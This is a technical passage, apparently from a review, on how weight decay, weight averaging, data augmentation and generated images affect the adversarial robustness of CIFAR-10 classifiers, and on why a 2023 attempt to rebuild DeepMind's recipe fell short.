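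**Batch normalisation and warm-up.** Pang and colleagues recommend running batch normalisation in eval mode during the attack, which keeps intermediate adversarial images out of its running statistics. Eval mode usually raised clean accuracy, but not always when combined with other changes. With Softplus and label smoothing of 0.1, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 53.01% to 52.21% and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate or the attack limit over the first 10 to 20 epochs, made little difference on either network.

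Combining changes improved robustness by less than the sum of their separate gains. On WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.70% with Softplus alone, 52.74% with label smoothing of 0.1 alone, and 53.01% with both. No combination of these minor changes had nearly as large an effect as weight decay.

### TRADES retrained

To see whether the result depended on plain PGD training, Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the higher weight decay. Their text credits the change from 0.0002 to 0.0005 with about four points of AutoAttack accuracy and about one point of clean accuracy. Their table shows a smaller effect in most cases:

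| Network and attack limit | Batch normalisation mode | AutoAttack at 0.0002 | AutoAttack at 0.0005 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, 0.031 | train | 51.52% | 53.51% | 1.99 |
| WRN-34-10, 0.031 | eval | 51.85% | 54.64% | 2.79 |
| WRN-34-10, 8/255 | train | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.89 |
| WRN-34-10, 8/255 | eval | 51.54% | 53.80% | 2.26 |
| WRN-34-20, 8/255 | train | 51.18% | 54.22% | 3.04 |
| WRN-34-20, 8/255 | eval | 50.59% | 54.39% | 3.80 |

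The average gain is 2.8 points. Only the WRN-34-20 pair in eval mode matches both figures in the text, with gains of 3.80 points under AutoAttack and 0.95 points in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used WRN-34-10 in eval mode with a limit of 0.031, and the gain in that setup was 2.79 points.

Even that figure depends on the comparison. Pang and colleagues trained this model five times with weight decay of 0.0005 and got an average of 54.28% with a standard deviation of 0.24, slightly below the 54.64% in the table. The weights Zhang and colleagues released scored 53.08%, so the five-run average was 1.20 points above the published model.

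The released weights also scored 1.23 points higher than the model retrained with the original weight decay of 0.0002. The two models had the same network, attack limit and batch normalisation mode, so the gap must come from some other difference, perhaps in the training schedule or the random seed. Pang and colleagues do not discuss the gap, but it means their low-weight-decay TRADES models may understate what the original recipe can achieve.

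The retrained models still moved to the top of the AutoAttack ranking for CIFAR-10 models without extra data. Changing one number put TRADES, a loss function from 2019, ahead of newer methods. It reached 54.39% on WRN-34-20, compared with 53.74% for a newer method on a network of the same size.

### False gains and underrated methods

A weak baseline can make a useless method look effective. Suppose a group invents a loss that does nothing for robustness, uses it to train a model with weight decay of 0.0005, and compares that model with a plain PGD model trained with 0.0002. On WRN-34-10, the group would report a gain of about 3.5 points under AutoAttack, all of it due to weight decay. This could happen without bad faith, for example if the group started from a codebase with the higher value and copied the baseline score from an older paper.

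The same mismatch can hide a real improvement. These are the AutoAttack scores of Pang and colleagues for plain PGD and TRADES on WRN-34-10, with a limit of 8/255 and batch normalisation in train mode:

| Weight decay | Plain PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads plain PGD by 2.22 or 1.64 points, depending on the value. If only TRADES uses the higher value, its lead grows to 5.11 points. If only plain PGD uses it, TRADES appears to be 1.25 points worse.

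In slides for a 2021 conference talk, Pang and colleagues used weight decay to explain why three papers had ranked TRADES and plain PGD differently. Zhang and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0002 for both methods, and Gowal and colleagues had used 0.0005 for both. Rice and colleagues, who found plain PGD ahead, had used 0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for PGD. Pang and colleagues concluded that none of the three papers was wrong.

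Careful tuning of one setting is not enough to make a baseline strong. Ghiasi and colleagues propose to recalculate weight decay at every step $t$:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla L_t\|}{\|\theta_t\|}$$

Adaptive weight decay keeps the pull of the weights towards zero in a constant ratio, $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$, to the gradient of the classification loss. To give ordinary weight decay a fair chance, the researchers tried up to twice as many values for it as for $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.19% with the best fixed value and 50.03% with the adaptive method, a gain of 4.84 points. Clean accuracy also improved, from 84.31% to 87.08%.

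However, the tuned baseline is weak by the standards of other groups. Gowal and colleagues had trained the same size of network, WRN-28-10, with plain PGD and a fixed weight decay of 0.0005, and measured 50.80% under a comparably strong set of attacks, which is higher than the adaptive result. Ghiasi and colleagues used seven attack steps instead of ten, a different learning rate schedule, and only 90% of the training images, holding out the rest for validation. Adaptive weight decay clearly improved their recipe, but it may not improve a stronger one by as much.

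Their comparison with other methods on CIFAR-10 has a related problem. They took the scores for older methods from another group's paper, including 48.46% for plain PGD training on WRN-32-10. The adaptive method, combined with a different optimiser, reached 54.04%, a lead of 5.58 points. Pang and colleagues had already reached 52.19% with plain PGD on a slightly deeper network, and against that score the lead would be less than two points.

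### Repeated runs, other datasets and other attacks

Almost all results in the 2020 audit come from single runs. The exceptions are two TRADES models that Pang and colleagues trained with five random seeds each, giving standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points. If other recipes vary by 0.24 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34. The losses from low weight decay are far too large to be chance, but warm-up, Softplus and batch normalisation mode mostly changed AutoAttack accuracy by amounts that chance could explain. Label smoothing helped at every strength on both networks, so a real benefit is likely, although the comparisons on each network share one baseline run and so are not independent.

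Pang and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not extend beyond CIFAR-10 and the training methods they tried. They checked two methods that need less computation: FastAT, which attacks with a single step, and FreeAT, which reuses gradients. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.07 and 1.42 points. These runs lasted 15 and 24 epochs, so a smaller effect would fit the idea that weight decay works partly by delaying overfitting.

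The best weight decay varies widely between datasets. Ghiasi and colleagues searched for the best fixed value on six of them and found 0.0000005 for SVHN, 0.0005 for CIFAR-100, 0.00089 for both CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.00211 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.005 for a set of flower photographs, which is 10,000 times the SVHN value. The networks differed too, but they used ResNet-18 for both SVHN and the flower photographs. A value copied from a CIFAR-10 recipe could therefore be a poor choice for another dataset.

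A weight decay value can also become a poor choice when another part of the training setup changes. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues replaced SGD with ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. With the old weight decay of 0.0005, robust accuracy stayed at about 22.5%, so ASAM appeared to give no benefit. A new search found a better value, 0.00281, and accuracy rose to 26.38%.

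Settings specific to adversarial training show the same dependence on data and network. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the attack limit during training and the share of adversarial examples in each batch. They trained 50 combinations on handwritten digits and 50 on SVHN, repeating each ten times. The most robust settings differed between the two datasets, and the SVHN results had several separate peaks. In a later search on SVHN, one setting gave 40.0% robust and 70.9% clean accuracy. Another gave 38.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy, a much better balance for most purposes.

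A full search over many settings takes a lot of computation. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, used about 50,000 hours of GPU time to test 19,208 configurations across three networks. They found that the ordinary and adversarial phases of training need different settings, and that tuning them separately reduced the error on adversarial inputs by up to 43%. Results from faster adversarial training methods also correlated well with those from slower ones, so a group could use the faster methods to narrow the search before training the final model.

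Whether higher weight decay improves robustness also depends on the attack, at least for models without adversarial training. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked them without access to their weights. They used transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on other networks and try them on the target, and query attacks, which submit altered images to the target and adjust them according to its output scores. They varied learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time and averaged three runs for each value.

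They conclude that lower weight decay helps against transfer attacks and higher weight decay helps against query attacks. For a single network, however, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 made little difference. Accuracy fell from 1% to 0% under the transfer attack and from 32% to 28% under the query attack, the latter contrary to the general claim. The same increase mattered much more for a group of three networks that each trained on a third of the data and had their outputs averaged. The group's accuracy fell from 53% to 6% under the transfer attack, but rose from 41% to 46% under the query attack and from 89% to 92% on clean data.

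These experiments show that a weight decay of 0.0005 is not a robust choice in general. They do not contradict Pang and colleagues, who trained on adversarial examples and tested mainly against attackers with full access to the network. Both studies found that robust accuracy changed a lot while clean accuracy changed little, so in either setting a group has to tune weight decay against the attack it cares about.

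## The DeepMind recipes: many small choices added together

The settings that distort comparisons between methods can also produce a stronger model when tuned together. In October 2020, the same month as the audit by Pang and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind published the results of training more than 150 networks. They combined known components, most of which added about one percentage point each, without proposing a new training method. This raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 53.74% to 57.20%, and from 59.53% to 65.88% with extra training photographs.

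### Ten runs of one baseline

The baseline is a WRN-28-10 trained with plain PGD training for 200 epochs. The learning rate drops tenfold halfway through and again at three-quarters. A second baseline adds 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of small web images from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The added images have no reliable labels, so a classifier trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images labels them, a technique known as pseudo-labelling. Each batch of 1,024 images is half CIFAR-10 and half added images.

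Gowal and colleagues ran each baseline ten times. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% with CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with the added photographs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as seems likely, two runs with identical settings typically differ by about 0.3 points.

Each of the other settings got two runs, both with early stopping on 1,024 validation images. The researchers kept the model with the higher validation score and attacked it on the full test set with AutoAttack's strongest parts and a further attack, MultiTargeted. Having two runs guards against one going badly wrong. It helps much less in choosing between two normal runs, because a score on 1,024 images has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. In a later paper, the DeepMind group reported an average difference of only 0.12 points between the two models on test data.

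A gain of a full point over the baseline is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a gain of a third of a point could be due to chance.

### The size of each part

The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when one part of the baseline changes.

| Change | CIFAR-10 alone | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of plain PGD | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
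| Swish activation instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| WRN-46-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Batch of 512 instead of 128 | +0.88 | – |
| CIFAR-10 images and photographs 3:7 instead of 1:1 | – | +0.95 |
| New selection of 500,000 photographs | – | +0.71 |

Swish, also called SiLU, replaces an input $x$ with $x/(1+e^{-x})$, a smooth curve that stays close to ReLU for large inputs. The paper's text reports a gain of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 alone, but the detailed results show 51.40% against 50.80%, a gain of 0.60. Swish was the best of five alternatives to ReLU, and even if none of the five had any real benefit, run-to-run variation would make the best one appear about 0.3 points better than ReLU. The larger gain with photographs makes a real benefit more likely. Smoothness alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since two other smooth functions, Softplus and ELU, did worse than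 ReLU in both settings.

Extra depth improved robustness more than extra width did. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 each took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 was more robust by 0.96 points when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 points when photographs were added to the training data.

The 3:7 ratio changes how often the network sees each image. There are ten times as many added photographs as CIFAR-10 images, so with equal shares each CIFAR-10 image comes up ten times as often as each added photograph. At 3:7 it comes up about four times as often. Moving further, to 1:9, lowered robust accuracy to 58.06%, slightly below the baseline.

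Gowal and colleagues also tried MART, a newer loss that treats correctly and wrongly classified images differently. One large network trained with MART and photographs had 71.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks. They would have chosen a different and worse recipe if they had relied on the weaker test.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network that never trains. After each training step $t$, the code moves the copy a little towards the current weights:

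$$\theta'_t = \tau\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_t$$

The trained weights are $\theta_t$, the averaged copy is $\theta'_t$, and the decay rate $\tau$ is slightly below 1. After repeated updates, the weights from $k$ steps ago make up a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average. This share halves about every 690 steps at $\tau = 0.999$. The copy is used for testing, while training continues from the original weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

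Without weight averaging, the most robust checkpoint appears shortly after the second drop in the learning rate, and accuracy then declines because of robust overfitting. A run that saves its weights a few epochs late misses the peak. The averaged weights change slowly because each training step contributes little to them. In the DeepMind runs, they reached a higher peak and stayed close to it for about 25 epochs, so the choice of stopping epoch mattered less. Averaging only delays the decline, because overfitted weights gradually replace the older ones in the average.

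The best decay rate $\tau$ depends on the rest of the recipe. On CIFAR-10 alone, a rate of 0.999 gave the gain of 1.41 points. With added photographs, the same rate lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points, and 0.995 was best. The baseline with added photographs uses batches of 1,024 images, while the CIFAR-10-only baseline uses batches of 128, so the same $\tau$ averages over eight times as many images.

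The final recipe therefore defines the rate as 0.995 per 1,024 images and uses the square root, about 0.9975, for batches of 512. Someone who copied 0.995 into code with batches of 128 would average over only an eighth of the intended span.

### How the parts combine

The final recipe uses TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and a WRN-70-16, plus the 3:7 ratio when photographs are available. The scores below are from AutoAttack. The middle column uses a network the same size as the earlier best model.

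| Data | Earlier best | New recipe, same size | New recipe, WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 53.74% (WRN-34-20) | 56.86% | 57.20% |
| With photographs | 59.53% (WRN-28-10) | 62.80% | 65.88% |

The larger network accounts for nearly half of the improvement with photographs, but for only 0.34 of the 3.46 points without them.

The separate gains come close to adding up. A plain WRN-34-20 trained on CIFAR-10 alone scored 52.91% in the DeepMind tests. Adding the gains for TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and the larger batch gives a predicted 56.91%, and the model that combined them scored 56.82% under the same attacks. For the WRN-28-10 with newly selected photographs, the same method gives a predicted 62.97%, and the result was 62.76%. Each gain has its own error, so some of this agreement must be luck. Pang and colleagues had found that their minor changes improved robustness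 less in combination than the sum of their separate gains.

This kind of progress is hard to reproduce. A reimplementation that omits one part loses about a point, which may look like normal variation. Omitting four parts brings the result down to roughly the level of earlier work.

### Choices that depend on the data

A few settings not listed among the improvements had larger effects than most of the listed improvements. On CIFAR-10 alone, the stepwise learning rate schedule gave 50.80%, while a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero along half a cosine wave, gave 47.49%. This loss was three times as large as the gain from TRADES. With added photographs, the loss shrank to 0.54 points. When the photographs were combined with weight averaging and a WRN-70-16, the cosine schedule was 0.24 points ahead, so Gowal and colleagues used it for their best model.

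That lead is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence for the cosine schedule is weak even there. The researchers also acknowledge that they may not have found the best version of each schedule. But a reader who copied the 65.88% model's schedule into a recipe without extra data could lose several points.

Changing the attack inside TRADES had an effect that similarly reversed with the training data. Maximising cross-entropy instead of the usual divergence raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76% when training on CIFAR-10 alone, but lowered it from 59.45% to 58.98% when training with additional photographs.

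Longer training did not reliably help either, even with early stopping. On CIFAR-10 alone, 400 epochs gave 50.16%, slightly less than 200 epochs did. With added photographs, 800 epochs gave 56.98%, compared with 58.41% for 400. Cutting weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.08 points here, compared with 5.76 points in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so even that effect depends on the rest of the recipe.

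The choice of photographs also affected the results. Carmon and colleagues had published a selection of 500,000 in 2019. Gowal and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different classifier. They removed copies of CIFAR-10 test images, scored the remaining photographs with the classifier, and took the highest-scoring ones for each class. Their selection of 500,000 gave 59.12%, compared with 58.41% for the earlier one. Selecting 200,000 gave 57.29%, and selecting a million gave 58.89%, perhaps because images with lower scores are less likely to show anything from the ten classes.

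The difference persisted in the final recipe. Under the same attacks, the WRN-70-16 reached 65.87% robust accuracy with DeepMind's own photographs and 65.06% with those of Carmon and colleagues. Both sets were selected from the same collection by the same written procedure, so a description such as "500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images" does not account for the 0.8-point difference.

### Data augmentation with weight averaging

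Training on the extra photographs raised the largest network's robust accuracy by more than eight points. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (March 2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues tried to match that gain using only the original 50,000 training images.

Their first approach was data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training images. Adversarial training already used small random shifts and flips. Cutout and MixUp (which blends two images) had not beaten early stopping in tests by Rice and colleagues. CutMix pastes a patch from one image over part of another.

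These methods became useful when combined with weight averaging. With ordinary shifts and flips, averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 only from 53.66% to 54.44%. With CutMix, the averaged network reached 57.50%, although without averaging the best CutMix checkpoint was no better than one trained with shifts and flips. Researchers who changed one setting at a time would therefore reject CutMix.

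*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of this part of the work, tests an explanation. CutMix prevents robust overfitting, so the network stays about equally robust after the learning rate drops. The researchers compared three snapshots from this period of one run. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got wrong an average of 888 that the other two got right. Networks that are equally good but make different errors usually do better as a group than any one of them does alone.

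Averaging the weights approximates averaging the predictions if the network responds almost linearly to small changes, as adversarially trained networks tend to do. When a run overfits, the average includes progressively worse snapshots. This is consistent with the best decay rates, which were the highest one tested for CutMix and 0.9925 for ordinary augmentation. The main comparison used 0.999 for both, so the ordinary baseline could probably have been slightly stronger.

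Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the ten-run test for this comparison and obtained 54.44 ± 0.39% without CutMix and 57.50 ± 0.24% with it. Variation between runs cannot explain the three-point gap. On a WRN-70-16, CutMix reached 60.07%, compared with 57.14% for the 2020 recipe.

### Generated images instead of photographs

The second approach was to generate new training images. Rebuffi and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Other researchers had trained it on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, so it used no outside photographs. The group generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier that was 95.68% accurate, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images for each class. These million images replaced the outside photographs, again at a ratio of 3:7.

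Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues later extended the method to 100 million images and 2,000 epochs in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The table combines results from the 2021 papers, all under the stronger set of attacks. The rows with photographs come from new runs with the set Carmon and colleagues selected.

| Training data | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 54.44% | 57.14% |
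| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| 1 million generated images | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 1 million generated images with CutMix | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 500,000 photographs | 63.05% | 65.88% |
| 500,000 photographs with CutMix | 62.06% | 66.56% |

A million generated images gave most of the benefit of the photographs, and 100 million gave slightly more, though photographs with CutMix still gave the highest score. The effect of CutMix again depended on the network, as it lowered the smaller network's score by about a point when photographs were available and raised the larger network's by 0.68 points.

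The choice of generator also matters. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images reached 55.99% with the older generator BigGAN and 55.51% with VDVAE, another older type. It reached 58.17% with StyleGAN2, although StyleGAN2's images scored better than the diffusion model's on a standard measure of realism. Gowal and colleagues suggest that useful images must be varied and must also differ from the training set. They looked for each generated image's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other generated images. For MixUp, 90% of the neighbours were training images. For the diffusion model, 29% were training images and 29% were test images, so its output covered the test images about as well as the training images.

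Even blurred patches of colour, sampled from a simple statistical fit to each class, improved robustness by 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. Using a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate reduced the robustness of the WRN-28-10 trained on diffusion images from 60.73% to 58.15%.

The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where five million generated images raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%. The approach became a standard starting point on CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues later extended it with better diffusion models.

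### What DeepMind released

DeepMind published its material in stages on a code page called *Adversarial Robustness*. The first release accompanied the 2020 paper and contained checkpoints and the code to evaluate them. In the March 2021 paper, DeepMind promised more checkpoints and the generated images. Both were available by October 2021, with a million images each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. DeepMind added a training pipeline after the images, so anyone who wanted to repeat the 2020 recipe before March 2021 had to write the training code from the paper's description.

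The checkpoints work in both Google's JAX and the more widely used PyTorch, but the official training code exists only in JAX. PyTorch users can confirm the published scores, but to train a model they have to use an unofficial version or write their own. Gowal and colleagues could not rule out that JAX prepares the images and sets the initial weights slightly differently from other groups' code.

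Hardware is another obstacle. DeepMind split each batch across 32 cores of Google's TPU v3, a processor built for neural networks. Training with a million generated images took 2.5 hours for a WRN-28-10 and six hours, or 192 core-hours, for a WRN-70-16. The 2,000-epoch runs would take about five times as long.

Splitting the batch also creates a choice in batch normalisation, which can compute its statistics from the 32 images on each core or from the whole batch of 1,024. A programmer with a single processor would naturally use the whole batch, and would have to read DeepMind's code to learn whether that matches the original.

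Nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the image selection for the best 2020 model from the official source, because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection over offensive images. DeepMind then declined to share its own selection until someone had checked every image by hand, and it recommended the generated images instead. The older set from Carmon and colleagues gave a lower score, 65.06%. The generated images remove this obstacle for the 63.58% model, but the download contains one million images, while the 66.10% result used 100 million.

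Even for the 63.58% model, the papers give different recipes. Rebuffi and colleagues report 800 epochs and an attack whose step size falls from 0.1 to 0.01 after five steps. Gowal and colleagues report the same clean and robust accuracy for the same network, but they give 400 epochs and a step size of 0.1, and do not mention reducing it.

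## The 2023 attempt to rebuild a leading recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to know how much extra computing power improves robustness, not to test DeepMind's recipe. They needed many models from a single codebase, so they trained 320, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. One was their version of the DeepMind recipe with a million generated images, and it fell well short of the published score.

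The group trained one model for every combination of its settings, 320 in total. It used four networks (WRN-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 and 70-16), two losses (plain PGD and TRADES), two activation functions (ReLU and GELU), and attacks of 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps. Training ran for either 100 epochs without weight averaging or 400 epochs with it, and either with or without the generated images.

The 2023 attempt built its code on timm, a PyTorch library of image models, and added adversarial training based on the descriptions in the papers. It also drew on code that other groups had released and on advice from Rahul Rade's unofficial PyTorch version of the DeepMind recipes. The resulting model is therefore a rebuild, but one based on more than the papers.

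The rebuilt WRN-70-16 reached 59.92%, and the best model in the grid reached 60.14%. Both are below the 60.73% that DeepMind had reported for a WRN-28-10 trained with the same generated images, even though the WRN-28-10 has less than a seventh as many parameters as the WRN-70-16.

### The score to match

Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% for the WRN-70-16, measured with the strongest parts of AutoAttack plus the MultiTargeted attack. AutoAttack alone gave 63.62%. The rebuild's score also comes from AutoAttack alone, so the comparable shortfall is 3.70 points, slightly more than the 3.66-point gap between the headline figures.

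One listing of DeepMind's released models gives 63.44% for a WRN-70-16, but this is a mislabeled WRN-28-10 result, not a correction. In the detailed results of Gowal and colleagues, 63.44% is the AutoAttack score of a WRN-28-10 trained with 100 million generated images, and the clean accuracy is 87.50% in both places.

### The two setups side by side

The table compares the two papers' descriptions. "Not stated" means that the paper gives no value, though the published code may contain one.

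| Part of the recipe | Original (2021) | Rebuild (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-70-16 | WRN-70-16 |
| Activation | Swish/SiLU | GELU |
| Added images | 1 million, generated | the same 1 million |
| CIFAR-10 to generated images | 3:7 in the companion paper, not stated for this network | not stated |
| Loss | TRADES, β not stated | TRADES, β not stated |
| Batch size | 1,024 | not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.4, falling to 0 on a cosine schedule | not stated |
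| Optimiser | SGD with Nesterov momentum | not stated |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | not stated |
| Epochs | 400 (about 19,000 updates) | 400 (updates not stated) |
| Averaging decay rate | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Attack in training | 10 steps with the Adam optimiser, step size 0.1 | 10 steps of PGD, step size not stated |
| Batch normalisation in the attack | not stated | no updates to the running record |
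| Checkpoint | best under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images | best under PGD-40 on a subset of test images |
| Runs | better of two | one |

Many of the missing values may well have matched, since Debenedetti and colleagues say they checked the architecture and hyperparameters carefully. But the activation function did not match. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the original as a GELU network, while Gowal and colleagues used Swish. The mix-up may come from a citation, because the DeepMind paper cites an article titled *Gaussian error linear units (GELUs)* for Swish.

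Swish and GELU are similar functions. Swish multiplies an input by a logistic curve and GELU by the cumulative normal curve, so an input of 1 becomes 0.73 under Swish and 0.84 under GELU. In DeepMind's earlier experiments, replacing ReLU with Swish added only 0.60 to 1.13 points, so the difference between Swish and GELU probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

DeepMind and the rebuild both used an averaging rate of 0.995, but its effect may also have differed between them. DeepMind set the rate for batches of 1,024, and the rebuild, which ran on fewer processors, may have used smaller batches.

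The attacks also differ in step size, although both take ten steps. With colour values from 0 to 1, Adam's step size of 0.1 is about 25/255, which is larger than the entire permitted range of 16/255. Its first step therefore pushes almost every value to its limit, and later steps can move values to the opposite limit. Ordinary PGD, with steps of 2/255, approaches the limit gradually.

The difference in checkpoint selection cannot explain why the rebuild did worse, because the rebuild chose its checkpoint on test images, which tends to raise the score a little.

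### Rebuilds that came closer

Rade's code page, also titled *Adversarial Robustness*, covers DeepMind's 2020 paper and the March 2021 paper on data augmentation. Its sample command gives several of the details missing above. It trains a WRN-28-10 with Swish activations, a batch size of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.4 and a β of 6, and draws 70% of each batch from the added images.

Rade gives no table of scores, only a warning to expect robust accuracy about 0.5 points below the 2020 paper's, because DeepMind's selection of photographs is not public. In DeepMind's own comparisons, using the older photographs lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the data alone could account for the expected loss. The warning suggests that the code had no large hidden fault, but it is weak evidence without published scores.

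Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they built on Rade's code and published the results. They wanted to see whether a newer diffusion model, EDM, would produce more useful training images. With a million of its images, a WRN-70-16 trained for 400 epochs reached 65.54%, almost two points above DeepMind's score and 5.6 points above the 2023 rebuild.

Better images explain some of that lead, so this result alone doesn't show that the code reproduces DeepMind's. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing this. The researchers generated a million images with an older diffusion model that, like DeepMind's, did not use class labels. The images were also similar in quality, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) of 2.98, compared with 3.15 for DeepMind's. A WRN-28-10 trained on these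 images reached 61.46%, compared with DeepMind's 60.73%.

| Network | Trained by | Generated images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | DeepMind | 1 million, FID 3.15 | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | Wang and colleagues | 1 million, FID 2.98 | 61.46% |
| WRN-28-10 | Wang and colleagues | 1 million from EDM, FID 1.82 | 63.35% |
| WRN-70-16 | DeepMind | 1 million, FID 3.15 | 63.62% |
| WRN-70-16 | Debenedetti and colleagues | the same 1 million | 59.92% |
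| WRN-70-16 | Wang and colleagues | 1 million from EDM | 65.54% |

The first two rows come closest to a successful rebuild, although the setups differ. Wang and colleagues used ordinary PGD steps of 2/255, a batch size of 512, a learning rate of 0.2 and label smoothing of 0.1. In a separate test, label smoothing added 0.52 points, which would account for most of their 0.73-point lead.

They also list a 2022 model by Pang and others that used the larger network, a million images from the older kind of diffusion model, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs. It scored 63.74%, almost the same as DeepMind's model. But Pang's group had also changed the training objective, so the match is only suggestive.

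Even the paper by Wang and colleagues contains a discrepancy that its stated settings do not explain. In two of its tables, a WRN-28-10 trained with five million images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs scores 64.05% or 64.25%, depending on the mix of images. In a third table, a model with the same description scores 65.21%. Five runs of a similar recipe had a spread of only 0.12 points, so the settings probably differed in some way that the paper leaves out, perhaps longer training.

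### Whether the shortfall shows that the method is brittle

Debenedetti and colleagues infer from their failed rebuild that the leading methods may depend on "relatively brittle features" that small changes in the training setup can disrupt. They recommend looking for recipes less sensitive to such changes before scaling up further. They concede that matching the original may be possible.

Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, which is more than nine times the largest spread in DeepMind's repeated runs and about thirty times the 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues reported.

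If the method were brittle, other groups that changed ordinary settings should also have lost several points. Wang and colleagues varied many of them on a WRN-28-10 with EDM images:

| Setting | Values tried | AutoAttack, lowest to highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 128 to 2,048 | 63.90% to 65.50% | 1.60 |
| β in TRADES | 2 to 8 | 62.32% to 63.35% | 1.03 |
| Data augmentation | six methods | 62.81% to 63.35% | 0.54 |
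| Label smoothing | 0 to 0.4 | 62.83% to 63.35% | 0.52 |

If the losses simply add up, losing 3.7 points would require the worst choice in all four rows. These ranges are also too wide to count as small changes. The recipe is sensitive enough to change the result of a comparison between two methods half a point apart, but no single row shows a loss close to the 2023 shortfall.

The 320 models also count against the brittleness explanation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 70% of their results, and it accurately predicted the rest from six features of the recipe. They also found that the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered less once they added generated images, which is the case in which their rebuild fell short. Within their own code, scores changed fairly predictably with the recipe. These results can't rule out sensitivity to a setting they held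 constant, such as the learning rate.

A larger error in how the rebuild used the generated images could account for much of the gap. DeepMind's WRN-70-16 scored 57.14% without any added images, so the million images had raised its score by 6.4 points. The rebuild scored only 2.8 points above that baseline.

The mixing ratio is one possible cause. Simply pooling the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the million generated ones would produce batches with less than 5% original images, compared with 30% at DeepMind's usual ratio. Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-28-10 trained on generated images alone reached 58.43%, 2.3 points less than with the best mix. There is no evidence of this pooling mistake in the rebuild, but its paper doesn't give the ratio, so readers can't rule it out.

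One of the grid's 320 combinations could have served as a control to narrow the search, because it is close to the original TRADES recipe: a WRN-34-10 with ReLU, ten attack steps, 100 epochs and no added images. The released TRADES model scores 53.08% under AutoAttack. If the new code came near that figure, the fault would probably lie in the parts that DeepMind added later, whereas a score several points lower would mean the fault lay in the basic training loop. Debenedetti and colleagues do not single out this result.

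The paper reports no confidence intervals because training takes so much compute. A single run of 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU hours. The paper gives this figure for a "WideResNet-76-10", a size that appears nowhere else in it and is probably a slip for 70-16. The usual way to find such a fault is to switch settings back one at a time until the score recovers, but most university groups don't have the compute to repeat runs this long. Running the search on a WRN-28-10 would take about a seventh as much compute.

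An undetected difference in code or settings therefore seems a more likely cause than a fragile method. Some doubt about the original recipe remains, because a careful team with the papers, the released code and a third party's advice ended up 3.7 points short and could not find out why.

### What the failed match does to the scaling law

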